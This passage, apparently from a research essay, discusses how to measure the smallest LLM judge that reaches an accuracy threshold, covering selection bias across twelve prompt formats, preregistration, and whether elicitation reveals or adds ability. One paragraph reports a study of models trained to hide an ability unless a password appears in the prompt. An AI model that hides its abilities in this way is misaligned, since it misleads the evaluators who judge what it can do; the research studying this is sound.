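### Picking the best of many formats

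If researchers try enough formats, the judge may pass in one of them by luck. Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 73% in all twelve formats, and researchers test each format on 500 pairs. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the twelve scores would average about 76%, and at least one score would reach 75% in about 87% of such experiments. In practice, the formats are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are partly correlated and the best score is inflated by less, but it is still inflated.

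Testing the chosen format on fresh pairs removes this bias, because the luck that raised its score doesn't carry over to new data. In the example, its expected score falls back to 73%. But fresh pairs don't correct for unequal effort in the search. If the researchers spend a week improving the prompt for one judge and an hour on another, the first will have an advantage that persists on fresh pairs. Every judge should therefore get the same list of formats and the same number of attempts.

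Researchers can also make their results look better by moving the bar or dropping a benchmark after seeing the scores. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators register their plan in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials, and explain any later changes. For a threshold, the plan would name the judges, the formats, the bar and how to treat ties and unreadable verdicts. It should also require a judge's whole margin of error to be above the bar for it to pass. Otherwise, a researcher who tests many small judges will probably find one that passes by chance, and because the threshold is the least capable judge that passes, that one result is enough to lower it.

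### Revealing ability and adding it

A more difficult objection is that better formats may enhance a model's ability rather than just reveal it. Evaluators call the search for a model's full ability elicitation, and *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes its aim as to "unlock or enhance" what the model can already do. The institute's examples range from clearer prompts to giving the model tools or having several copies debate. It cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more computation in training would have.

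If developers increase a model's size and its training data in proportion, 5 to 20 times the computation is enough to train a model about 2.2 to 4.5 times as large. An elicitation gain equivalent to that much extra computation would let an 8-billion-parameter judge perform like one with 18 to 36 billion. The research was not about judging, so this only illustrates how far elicitation could move a threshold. It would be misleading to say the 8-billion-parameter model had that ability all along.

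How much of a result to credit to the judge depends on what the format supplies. Reasoning adds computation, but the judge still writes every word, so it seems fair to credit the result to the judge as long as the researchers report how much computation it used. Few-shot examples add a little human knowledge, and a classifier trained on human labels adds much more. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds the ability of a much stronger model, so the resulting accuracy measures the two models together.

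*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Lu and others, who apply a similar distinction to emergent abilities in general. They attribute the apparent abilities to a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

The distinction often matters little to a developer. If the examples or the classifier will also be available when the judge is in use, the threshold should be measured with them. The distinction matters more for claims about what models of a given size can do on their own.

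Elicitation can also stop too early. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that researchers have often found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. It tests elicitation methods on models that its researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Those researchers know the ability exists, but nobody knows whether a thirteenth format would succeed after Mistral's twelve failures at 75%. A measured threshold is therefore an upper limit on the capability the task requires, and later work can lower that limit.

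### The case for a common format

Some developers may object that a best-format threshold describes a situation they will never be in. A company whose training system is already built around pairwise verdicts with reasoning needs to know which judges work in that system. NAAIMES advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as closely as practical. If a company expects to replace its judge every few months without rewriting the prompts, testing every judge in a common format is more realistic.

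This supports testing judges in the format the company uses, which may not be the one researchers chose. A developer who can still choose a format has no reason to reject Llama for doing badly at pairwise ranking.

Using one good format for all judges may also lower their results only slightly. On MT-Bench, pairwise scoring with expected scores and no reasoning comes within 1.5 points of every judge's best result. On RewardBench, pointwise scoring with expected scores and no reasoning comes within 2.5 points. But these are different formats, and a developer would have to test both to find out which one suits a new task.

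*CreditAudit* argues that a test with a single format can't distinguish a model that is strong in general from one that happens to suit that format. The prompts people use also change over time, as they add rules or ask for a different output. Across the twelve formats on RewardBench, GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 84.0% to 90.5%, Llama's from 58.9% to 79.3% and Prometheus's from 48.2% to 75.2%. A developer who expects the format to change might therefore require a judge to pass in all twelve. With a threshold of 75%, GPT-4o is the only one of the four judges that would pass.
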